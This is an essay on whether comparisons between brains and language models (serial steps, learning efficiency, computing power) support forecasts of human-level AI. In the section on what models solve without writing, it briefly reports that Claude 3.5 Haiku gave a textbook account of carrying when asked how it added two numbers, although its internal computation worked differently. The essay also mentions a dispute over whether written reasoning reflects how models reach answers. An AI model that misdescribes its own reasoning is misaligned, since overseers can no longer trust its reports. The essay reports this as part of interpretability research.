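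In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues proved a version of this for arithmetic, again assuming a widely believed conjecture. A transformer of fixed depth cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions directly unless its size grows extremely fast with their length, but a transformer of constant size can do it by writing out the working. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows that working as long as the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can compute, while working proportional to the input's length adds more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten tokens of working and a thousand.

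Zhiyuan Li and colleagues gave a more general result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A constant-depth transformer that writes out T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained transformers on tasks such as combining rearrangements and repeatedly squaring a number. Writing out the steps greatly raised accuracy, especially for models with few layers.

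These theorems prove that suitable weights exist but, like Sutskever's argument, leave open whether training will find them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that reinforcement learning could train a language model to make good use of long chains of thought. Nine years earlier, Sutskever had told Beyer that networks, although highly parallel, draw their power from their sequential part, and that models able to do more sequential computation should be even more successful.

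### Problems that more chips cannot shorten

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems requires more serial steps, and that adding parallel computation is not enough. In the paper's example, a solver can fill many blanks in an easy Sudoku independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones get faster with more processors.

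Their definition of an inherently serial problem is stricter than the limit on a single pass. A problem qualifies only if every circuit of manageable size that solves it needs a depth that grows faster than any fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem does not qualify, because the number of rounds it needs grows too slowly. One of their examples is Rule 110, which starts from a row of black and white cells and sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. The rule has only eight cases, but there seems to be no way to find the thousandth row without working through nearly all the rows before it. Predicting many colliding balls is similar, because someone could arrange the balls to act as a computer. All this assumes that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps have no parallel shortcut, which is also widely believed but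 unproven.

Liu and colleagues also cite practical evidence. On four sets of mathematics problems, models did better when they used a fixed number of tokens for one long chain of reasoning than when they split the tokens among several short chains and took a majority vote. In a simulated walking task, a network with eight narrow layers did better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide.

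Parallel attempts can also be useful without voting. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a reasoning model skip its usual thinking phase and write many proofs at once, while a program checked whether any of them was correct. This method solved 36.4% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs, compared with 34.8% for one attempt with full thinking. It used about a quarter of the tokens and was more than six times faster. One correct attempt is enough with a checker, whereas voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. The model still wrote out each proof, so it was not reasoning in a single pass, but the result suggests that long chains of reasoning sometimes contain a search that could have run in parallel.

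Liu and colleagues accept that their claims concern the hardest cases of a problem, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. A billiards player, for example, can choose a good shot without predicting every collision. Their theorems therefore don't establish how many real tasks are inherently serial, which is an empirical question.

If many problems have to be solved one step after another, AI companies cannot overcome the difficulty just by buying more chips, because a second chip lets them run another chain of thought but does not make the first one finish sooner. The same difficulty affects training. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) explores the hypothesis that many problems are serial in this way, and tries models that process a long series of actions strictly in order. It reports that such training is close to the worst case for current hardware, which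 engineers designed for parallel work.

Serial problems constrain people as well, though. In an hour, neurons can take only a limited number of steps one after another, which limits what a person can work out in that time. An unaided person can't solve a problem that requires at least a billion sequential steps, so an AI could fail at it and still be human-level.

### Counting the steps in an hour of thought

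At 100 neural steps a second, an hour of human thought contains at most 360,000 steps in sequence. A model that writes 30,000 tokens through 100 layers has a serial depth of up to 3 million steps, about eight times as many. By this rough count, reasoning models already have enough serial depth for an hour of human thought.

The lead depends on counting one layer as equal to one neural firing. If one firing equals five to eight layers, as in the study by Beniaguev and colleagues, the hour of thought comes to 1.8 to 2.9 million layers, and most of the lead disappears. But a single layer of a large model can compare the current position with thousands of earlier ones, which no neuron can do in one firing.

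A model also passes very little from one forward pass to the next. Later passes can reread some of the internal results from earlier positions, but each layer can draw only on what the layers below it computed. The final layer's result therefore reaches the bottom of the stack only through the chosen token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, so 30,000 tokens carry at most about 510,000 bits, or 64 kilobytes. In the brain, millions of neurons carry their state forward at every step.

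Deliberate human thought may also have a narrow channel, since people can hold only a few items in mind. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in and act on information at about ten bits a second in tasks such as typing and playing video games. That is 36,000 bits an hour, much less than the model's 510,000. But their figure measures behaviour, and the brain may pass far more information from step to step than behaviour shows.

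Not every step in a sequence adds useful depth. Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, may take hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, even an unlimited number of steps lets these models solve only the problems that a constant-depth circuit could solve. They do not extend this result to chains of thought, but a chain can also waste steps, for example by restating the question or checking the same sum three times. The figure of 3 million is therefore an upper limit on the serial work in the chain.

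### Response times and chains of thought

A more direct comparison tests whether the same problems take both of them longer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. The number of tokens a model wrote before answering predicted how long people took, both for individual problems and for types of problem. Arithmetic was among the types that took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the visual puzzles took the most of both.

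Question length could explain some of the match between people's response times and how much models write, because long questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Problem length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times, which accounts for about 45% of the variation. After the researchers removed the effect of length from both sides, a clear relation remained for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The results for all models were much the same when the researchers counted only problems that people and models had answered correctly.

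The match between a model's token counts and human effort does not seem to depend on the model's reasoning budget. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied this budget in two GPT-OSS models and found about the same match at each setting. Both models belong to one family, so others might behave differently. The study also describes token count as a coarse measure of effort, since a model may need only its early layers to determine some tokens but nearly all its layers for others.

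De Varda's study drew several critical replies, including a dispute over whether a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the reasoning can reflect how much work a problem takes even if the description is inaccurate. That is reasonable, but it limits what the match between people and models can show. A sum with more digits takes more steps for a child, an abacus and a language model, so similar step counts may come from the problems themselves and reveal little about the procedure. In terms of likelihood ratios, a match that almost any competent solver would produce should hardly change a forecast of human-level AI.

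### What models solve without writing anything

Models can now answer some mathematics problems at once that would take people minutes. If serial depth were the main limit on thinking, they would manage only what people do in about a second. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a good school competitor about three and a half minutes. The length of problem that the best models could solve half the time had doubled roughly every nine months. Claude Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

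A person's brain has time for 21,000 neural steps in three and a half minutes. Anthropic has not published the number of layers in Opus 4.5, but if it has about 100, it did in about 100 steps what takes a person thousands, so it can't have followed the person's procedure step by step.

An earlier Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), shows how a model can avoid working step by step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, so neither had to wait for a carry. The model then combined the two results into 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the textbook method of carrying the one. A very wide network can also store the results of many small problems and look them up.

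People and models can trade serial steps for parallel computation in different proportions, so we can't infer how many steps a machine needs from how many a person takes. This weakens forecasts based on how long people take, since some problems that are slow for people may be quick for a highly parallel network, and vice versa.

### Clock speeds and firing rates

People often compare a computer chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate. A modern AI chip runs at about 2 billion cycles a second and a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, so the chip is 20 million times faster. If that were the ratio of thinking speeds, a model would do more than 2,000 years of human thought in an hour.

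In one tick, however, the chip does only a small part of the arithmetic in one layer. A large model might generate 50 to 100 tokens a second, so with 100 layers it completes 5,000 to 10,000 layers a second. That is 50 to 100 times the rate of neural steps. If each firing counts as five to eight layers, the advantage falls to between about 6 and 20 times. Rumelhart's million-fold gap is sound as a comparison of parts, and he used it only to argue that the brain must organise its work differently from a computer. It is misleading as a measure of how much faster one system solves problems than the other.

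Even a correct ratio of model speed to brain speed would not show that human-level AI is near, because running a model faster does not enable it to do tasks it otherwise cannot do. Once a model can do a task, greater speed lets it do more of that work each day, though it does not shorten the wait for a laboratory experiment or a customer's reply.

### From quick tasks to long ones

The ten-layer argument was useful evidence when Sutskever first relied on it. Around 2012, the test scores of neural networks gave little reason to expect them to match people at recognising objects. The speed of human vision showed that a fairly shallow network might be enough, which was informative because no network had yet performed that well. In 2016 Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, offered managers a similar rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than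 a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. The rule held up well for recognising images and speech.

Neither argument implied a date for human-level AI, and not all comparisons of brains and networks pointed to an early one. In a blog post on the brain and deep learning, Dettmers (2015) combined estimates of how much the brain computes with his knowledge of high-performance computing. He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress driven by AI, was unlikely this century.

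People disagree about whether the analogy bears on tasks that take days or months. Those who think it does can point out that chains of thought have removed the clearest objection, that a transformer has too few serial steps. Even a month of work, or about 160 hours, contains at most 57.6 million serial neural steps. A model with 100 layers performs that many in 576,000 tokens, which takes about an hour and a half at 100 tokens a second.

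The same figures show why a count of steps is not enough. AutoGPT could also have run for 576,000 tokens in 2023, but it would have spent most of them repeating itself. Serial depth makes a long computation possible, but each step still has to be good. Suppose a project has 160 one-hour stages and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it will finish the project correctly only about 20% of the time. Time horizons, which measure the length of task that models complete at a stated success rate, reflect this problem directly, while serial depth does not.

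The disagreement is partly about what a month of human work consists of. If it is a long series of short tasks joined by notes, then a model's success at short tasks, with a chain of thought to connect them, is evidence about long ones. But a new employee who spends a month on a project is usually better at it by the end, because her brain has changed. The 100-step rule assumed that the connections between neurons stay the same during a task. That is nearly true for a task that takes a tenth of a second, but clearly false for one that takes a month.

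## Do people learn in ways that current models do not?

The strongest argument that human-level AI is still far off is that people learn in ways current models do not. A person becomes a competent adult after encountering a tiny fraction of the text that a language model trains on, and keeps learning from each day's work. A model's weights stay fixed once its training ends. If most intellectual jobs depend on human-like learning and nobody knows how to build it, progress could stall however well models do on tests of what they learned in training.

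### 100 million words against 15 trillion tokens

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives both halves of the usual comparison. A 13-year-old has met about 100 million words, while Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is a ratio of

15,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 150,000

The paper puts the difference at three to four orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but its own figures give slightly more than five. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, which lowers the factor to about 110,000. Reading for two hours a day at 250 words a minute adds about 11 million words a year to a person's total. After 20 years, that total is about 320 million words, and the factor is still about 35,000, above the paper's range.

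These figures measure how much text a model was trained on, which may be more than it needed. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million and 10 million words for the 2026 round. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) lists transcribed talk with children, telephone conversations, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles among the training text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers want to make training cheaper and to have models learn in conditions close enough to a child's that experiments on them can tell us something about human learning.

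In the first round, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly checked grammar, for example whether a model gives "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks". So a network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child gets. No entry has come close to a 13-year-old's ability to follow an argument or learn algebra, so these models seem to fall behind people more in knowledge and reasoning than in language.

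### What the comparison leaves out

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, writes that animals start life with specialised brain structures produced by evolution, while most AI systems start with a generic design and need a great deal of data to develop specialised parts. His statement was published with *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026). On this view, a model's training corresponds to both evolution and childhood learning, so comparing it with a single childhood is unfair.

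The size of the genome limits how much this reply can explain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the whole body. Llama 3's training text, at about 4 bytes a token, came to about 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times as much. People therefore can't have inherited much knowledge of the world through evolution, though they could have inherited a good way of learning and some useful initial wiring.

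Sutskever took up the same question in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sight and movement evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, so children may inherit much of their skill at both. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, yet people learn them reliably from little data. He thought this suggested that people have a better method of learning than current models do.

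Children also take in much more than words, but the amount they see can't be what makes them quick learners. LeCun has often used a calculation about sight to show how much they take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes, nearly twice the 60 trillion in Llama 3's text. But each second of sight mostly repeats the one before. Children born blind also learn language, with modest delays at most, and grow up to reason as well as anyone else.

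The comparison also leaves out what a model can learn from its prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later research found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences and hardly any from the explanations of grammar, so the model did not learn from the book quite as a linguist would. It still learned something new from very little text, without any change to its weights. It had already been trained on trillions of tokens, but an adult who learns a language in a few months also draws on decades of earlier learning.

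### Learning that lasts

A model loses what it learns from its input when the session ends, unless software saves it as notes. Fellous and colleagues describe language models as having only two time scales: long, expensive training, and fast use that doesn't change the weights. Animals learn on many scales in between, from seconds to years.

Changing a model's weights during use, which researchers call continual learning, tends to damage what the model already knows, because the same weights serve many skills. If engineers train a model only on a company's invoices, backpropagation will adjust the weights to reduce errors on invoices, even if the changes make the model's French worse. Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing in old examples, which takes more computation, or by training only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the model can learn. People form new memories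 every day and consolidate them during sleep with little harm to older ones.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) go further in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They claim that models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use, and that their human developers do the learning by collecting data, choosing what to reward and building a new model when the old one no longer fits. By contrast, a toddler with a new toy might try it at random, watch another child or listen to an adult's instructions, and she decides for herself when to switch.

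The three researchers propose a system with corresponding parts. System A learns by observing. It finds patterns well, but it cannot choose what to look at next and struggles to tell causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, which reveals causes but can take an enormous number of trials. System M decides when to use each and which data to learn from. They suggest building the system by imitating evolution, with an outer process that adjusts how the system starts out and an inner one in which it learns over a lifetime. They call the proposal a high-level roadmap and give no date for completing it.

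Patel objects that current models don't learn ordinary jobs as well as people do. In 2025 he asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions would be good enough, yet people improve a model's work on a task in roughly this way. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to release some form of continual learning within a year, but thought learning on the job as well as people do might take another five to ten years.

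He also took the companies' spending as evidence that models were not about to learn on the job. The companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using office software, and much of that training would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. This evidence is weak, because a skill that earns money now can be worth training even if it is obsolete in two years.

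### Why the brain probably cannot run backpropagation

A network with billions of weights has to work out which of them contributed to a mistake. In a small network with input x, one hidden layer h and output y, the calculation is

h = f(W₁x) and y = W₂h

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f is a simple function applied to each unit. Let e be the error signal, which is how much the penalty would change with a small change in each output. Backpropagation changes the weights in proportion to

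- for W₂: −e hᵀ
- for W₁: −[(W₂ᵀe) ⊙ f′(W₁x)] xᵀ

where ᵀ turns a table's rows into columns and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first line uses only the activity at one end of a connection and the error at the other. The second has to find out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. It does so by sending e backwards through W₂, the same weights the signal used on its way forward.

A synapse carries signals in only one direction, so it cannot send an error back. The brain has separate fibres running from later areas to earlier ones, but for these to carry the error back correctly, their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that would keep billions of pairs equal. An artificial network also has to keep its original activity until the error arrives, whereas a brain is already processing the next sight or sound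 by then. As far as anyone knows, a synapse can use only what is available locally: the activity of the two cells it joins, and chemicals such as dopamine that the brain releases over a wide area.

The brain might still do something similar to backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, and small networks learned anyway because their forward weights adapted to the random ones. This method does much worse than backpropagation on hard image tasks. In 2020 Beren Millidge and colleagues showed that a local rule, in which each layer predicts the activity of another, can come close to backpropagation's results under certain conditions. Nobody has shown that the brain uses either method.

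### Which method is better

In a 2023 online exchange, someone asked people who expected human-level AI soon why it wouldn't need the elaborate structures that support human intelligence. One answer was that backpropagation can send a signal from any part of a network to any other, while the brain relies on local information. This would explain why brains need so much specialised structure and artificial networks don't. Another answer, close to Kokotajlo's argument about evolution, was that much of the brain's structure may reflect limits on energy and the demands of a body. A third person suggested that training produces any complexity a network needs, as evolution did for the brain. The questioner replied that evolution shaped the brain's design, whereas training resembles one individual's development within a fixed design.

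The first answer drew on Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s and spent years looking for the brain's equivalent. By 2023 he suspected that backpropagation was the better method. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton estimated that large language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person. Backpropagation therefore seemed to pack much more knowledge into each connection.

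Hinton and Sutskever can both be right, because they measure different kinds of efficiency. In 30 years a person lives for about a billion seconds, so a brain has around 100,000 connections for every second of experience. It can use connections wastefully but has to learn as much as possible from each experience. A language model is in the opposite position, because it has far more tokens of text than weights. Which kind of efficiency matters more for a forecast depends on the tasks that remain. Where text is plentiful, Hinton's comparison favours machines and gives no reason to expect a delay. The brain's method has the advantage in a job where each mistake has serious consequences and no two situations are alike.

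Sutskever thought models generalise much worse than people, which could explain why they did so well on tests but had so little effect on the economy. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and expected an age of research to follow. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He runs a company that has raised $3 billion to pursue his ideas for building one, but he declined to describe them, so outsiders cannot judge how much the estimate rests on evidence.

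In a statement for the workshop report, Christopher Kanan of the University of Rochester distinguishes the automation of economic work from human-like intelligence. He expects current systems to change the economy without ever learning as people do. He predicts that the first truly human-like systems will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be language models.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to studying the safety of brain-like AI, concluded from these differences that language models will never be able to do some things that people can. His example is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help, but he doesn't conclude that human-level AI is far off.

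Byrnes regards the cortex as a single learning algorithm repeated across the brain's surface with small variations. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and it evolved for life on the savannah, but people have since used it to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. He argues that language models get most of their power from imitating human text, so they gain abilities quickly but cannot go far beyond what people already know. Children do not need such examples to imitate. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created a new sign language with its own grammar.

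Byrnes expects very fast progress once someone finds the algorithm. A system that can't copy human knowledge must work everything out for itself, so it will look unimpressive for a long time, and most of the difficult work will be over by the time it is plainly useful. He compares this to AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go from nothing and needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. He guesses that superintelligence would follow within two years and take at most 30 person-years of further research. Training might need no more than a consumer graphics card. He usually says all this will happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", or 2030 to 2050, and adds that nobody knows.

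Some readers of Byrnes's argument denied that the brain is simple, since a few pages can describe a transformer and backpropagation, while neuroscientists still struggle to understand the cortex. Byrnes could answer that an algorithm may be short and still hard to find. A more damaging objection is that the cortex learns well but does roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a model that predicts its input. Language models would then lack what older brain structures supply, such as motivation, and engineers could add it step by step, making progress more gradual than Byrnes expects. Another reader pointed out that several quite different network designs perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that scale matters more than the algorithm. The reply was that all these designs might share the same weakness.

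Another reader thought that if language models stalled, a better approach was unlikely within ten years, because neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without finding it. One person replied that researchers can now cheaply run as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime, but thought this alone justified no more than about a 25% chance within a decade.

Events since 2025 have weakened the claim about a ceiling. In the discussion of Byrnes's argument, someone who worked in mathematics reported that OpenAI's o3 failed more than 95% of the time on non-trivial proofs. By July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI was crediting GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. A model that solves an open problem has gone beyond existing human knowledge, at least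 where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Byrnes's example of founding a company still stands, because it can't be checked in this way.

If he is right, the difference in learning makes the date of human-level AI more uncertain as well as later. A forecaster would have to spread the probability over several decades and expect little warning, because steady gains by language models would not help predict when someone will find the other algorithm.

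### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation built a test to measure how quickly a system learns something new. The foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything that people can, as efficiently as they do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and nothing explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The player therefore has to experiment, work out how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

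The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If h is the number for a typical person who finished the level and a is the number the AI took, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not finish them all.

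In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from the "Standard" harness, a simple set-up that is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, which recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

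Astra also scored 99.9% that day with a different harness, the "Provider Adapter", which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of this 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. The comparison combines the effects of a better model and better memory. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, far above its best Standard score. OpenAI had already found in July that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing the record tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

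The higher figure is still informative because people remember their own train of thought between moves, and the adapter is closer to how they play in that respect. In an adapter run at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games.

Training on similar games might explain some of the result. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, when solving puzzles from the earlier ARC tests, used the tests' own colour code without being told it. This suggests that similar puzzles were in its training data. Outsiders can't check whether Astra trained on games like the new ones. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot learn unfamiliar rules from a few trials.

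### From 20 minutes to several months

The designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. A working month is about 480 times as long. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize itself cautions that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Astra's weights stayed the same throughout, so everything it learned about a game was in its input and its notes. For tasks of this length, ordinary software can make up for the model's fixed weights, which supports Brockman's view that where a system stores its memory is a detail. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run programs, and it built a small library of code for one maze game, starting with a route-finder and adding code for fights and moving guards. A system could go on collecting such tools for months.

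The approach works best when a skill can go into notes or code. Patel's saxophone student learns things that neither she nor her teacher could write down, and an experienced manager's sense that a project is going wrong may be just as hard to write down. Longer inputs and better notes might still be enough for most intellectual work, but a 20-minute game is too short to test this. A direct test would give a model and a new employee the same job for several months, with no retraining of the model by engineers, and compare how much each improves. Until someone runs that test, a forecaster can assume that models now learn quickly within a task, but has to estimate separately how long it will be before they can learn on the job.

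## What do the differences in hardware change?

Hardware belongs to the lowest of Marr's three levels, where a similarity implies the least about performance. But if a brain did a million times more computation than any machine could, human-level AI might still require decades of improvement in chips, however good the learning method. Forecasters have therefore long tried to estimate how much computation a brain does and compare it with what the computers of their day could do.

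### How much a brain computes

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do every mental task a brain can do, given the right software. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), measures computation in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer does each second.

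That figure could be much higher than the minimum. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, uses the example of someone who wants to build a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

His main method counts signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes therefore reach a synapse each second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each one:

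- low end: 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high end: 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount. He thinks learning probably fits within the same range and that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread slowly through the tissue, add little.

A second method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. An image network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. In Carlsmith's middle case, fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and this kind of recognition uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls his estimates of the multiplier and the percentage "very made-up". The same method applied to the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much one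 thinks the retina does.

The other two methods are less direct. One uses the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information, which would limit an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts to about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. The other compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith reports rough estimates from the latter method, ranging from 10¹⁴ or less up to 3 × 10¹⁷, but had not checked them.

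Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The range is wide because nobody can reliably measure what a neuron computes in a living brain, and nobody knows which of its details matter. Using the detailed neuron model of Beniaguev and colleagues for every cell could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If groups of noisy neurons do the work of one reliable unit, less than 10¹³ might be enough. He finds the arguments for lower figures stronger, though he acknowledges that the experts he spoke to may have leaned that way.

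### One chip and one brain

Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that equals the computing power of one brain. Across his main range, it equals anywhere from a hundredth of a brain to a hundred brains.

Other quantities give very different results. If storing the strength of a synapse takes one byte, 10¹⁴ synapses fill 100 terabytes.

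| Quantity | Brain | One H100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | equal |
| Memory | 100 terabytes | 80 gigabytes | brain has 1,250 times as much |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts | chip uses 35 times as much |
| Signal speed | up to 100 metres a second | about 150 million metres a second | chip is 1.5 million times faster |

A machine with the brain's memory would need 1,250 of these chips. It would draw 875 kilowatts, as much power as 44,000 brains, and have 1,250 times the computation of one brain. Newer chips narrow the memory gap. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has 288 gigabytes, so about 350 would be enough to match the brain's memory.

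The claim that a single chip matches a brain therefore holds only for arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that memory and communication are plentiful, and he himself warns against using it to decide which actual computer could match a person.

### Storing and computing in the same place

A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it to the signal passing through. An AI chip stores its weights in memory beside the processor and has to move them to the processor before each use.

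An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. Even if it had room for 100 terabytes of weights, reading them once would take 30 seconds. Multiplying each weight by a signal and adding up the results takes two operations per weight, or 0.2 seconds for all of them, so the processor would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

Moving weights also takes energy. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimates that carrying a brain's worth of weights three centimetres from memory to processor takes nearly 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second takes about 300 kilowatts. A brain sends only its neurons' outputs that far, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses.

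Engineers reduce the work of moving weights to the processor by using each weight for many users' conversations once it arrives. Cannell calculates that a 2021 graphics chip had enough computation to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 chips could hold the network and together run about 1,000 copies of it. Each copy would then use the equivalent of roughly one chip and less than a kilowatt, but running only one copy would still take all the chips.

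### How close the brain is to the limits of efficiency

Cannell argues that the brain, which he estimates runs on 10 watts, is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be on that much power. If he is right, human-level AI becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long improvement in chips, and there will be little room to improve the hardware afterwards. If brains are very inefficient, human-level AI could arrive well before chips stop improving.

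Cannell's argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cannell thinks that a reliable bit takes up to about 50 times as much energy, and that a signal in a wire uses a similar amount again for every nanometre or so it travels. He estimates from the length of the brain's wiring that its signals need about 1 watt, and he adds 0.1 to 1 watt for its synapses. The 10 watts the brain actually uses would then be within about a factor of ten of the limit.

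*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. DaemonicSigil argues that a machine can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, so physics requires only the Landauer minimum, however reliable the bit is. Cannell assumes that synapses multiply with analogue signals, which takes about 6,000 electronvolts for each precise multiplication, but the minimum for a digital multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

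A prize contest on the question produced a practical counterexample, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. One entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data using about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's claimed minimum of about 10. Steven Byrnes, another winner, objected to the idea that a wire copies a bit from one nanometre to the next, because the voltage in a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same time. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it but still found many of the design trade-offs sensible.

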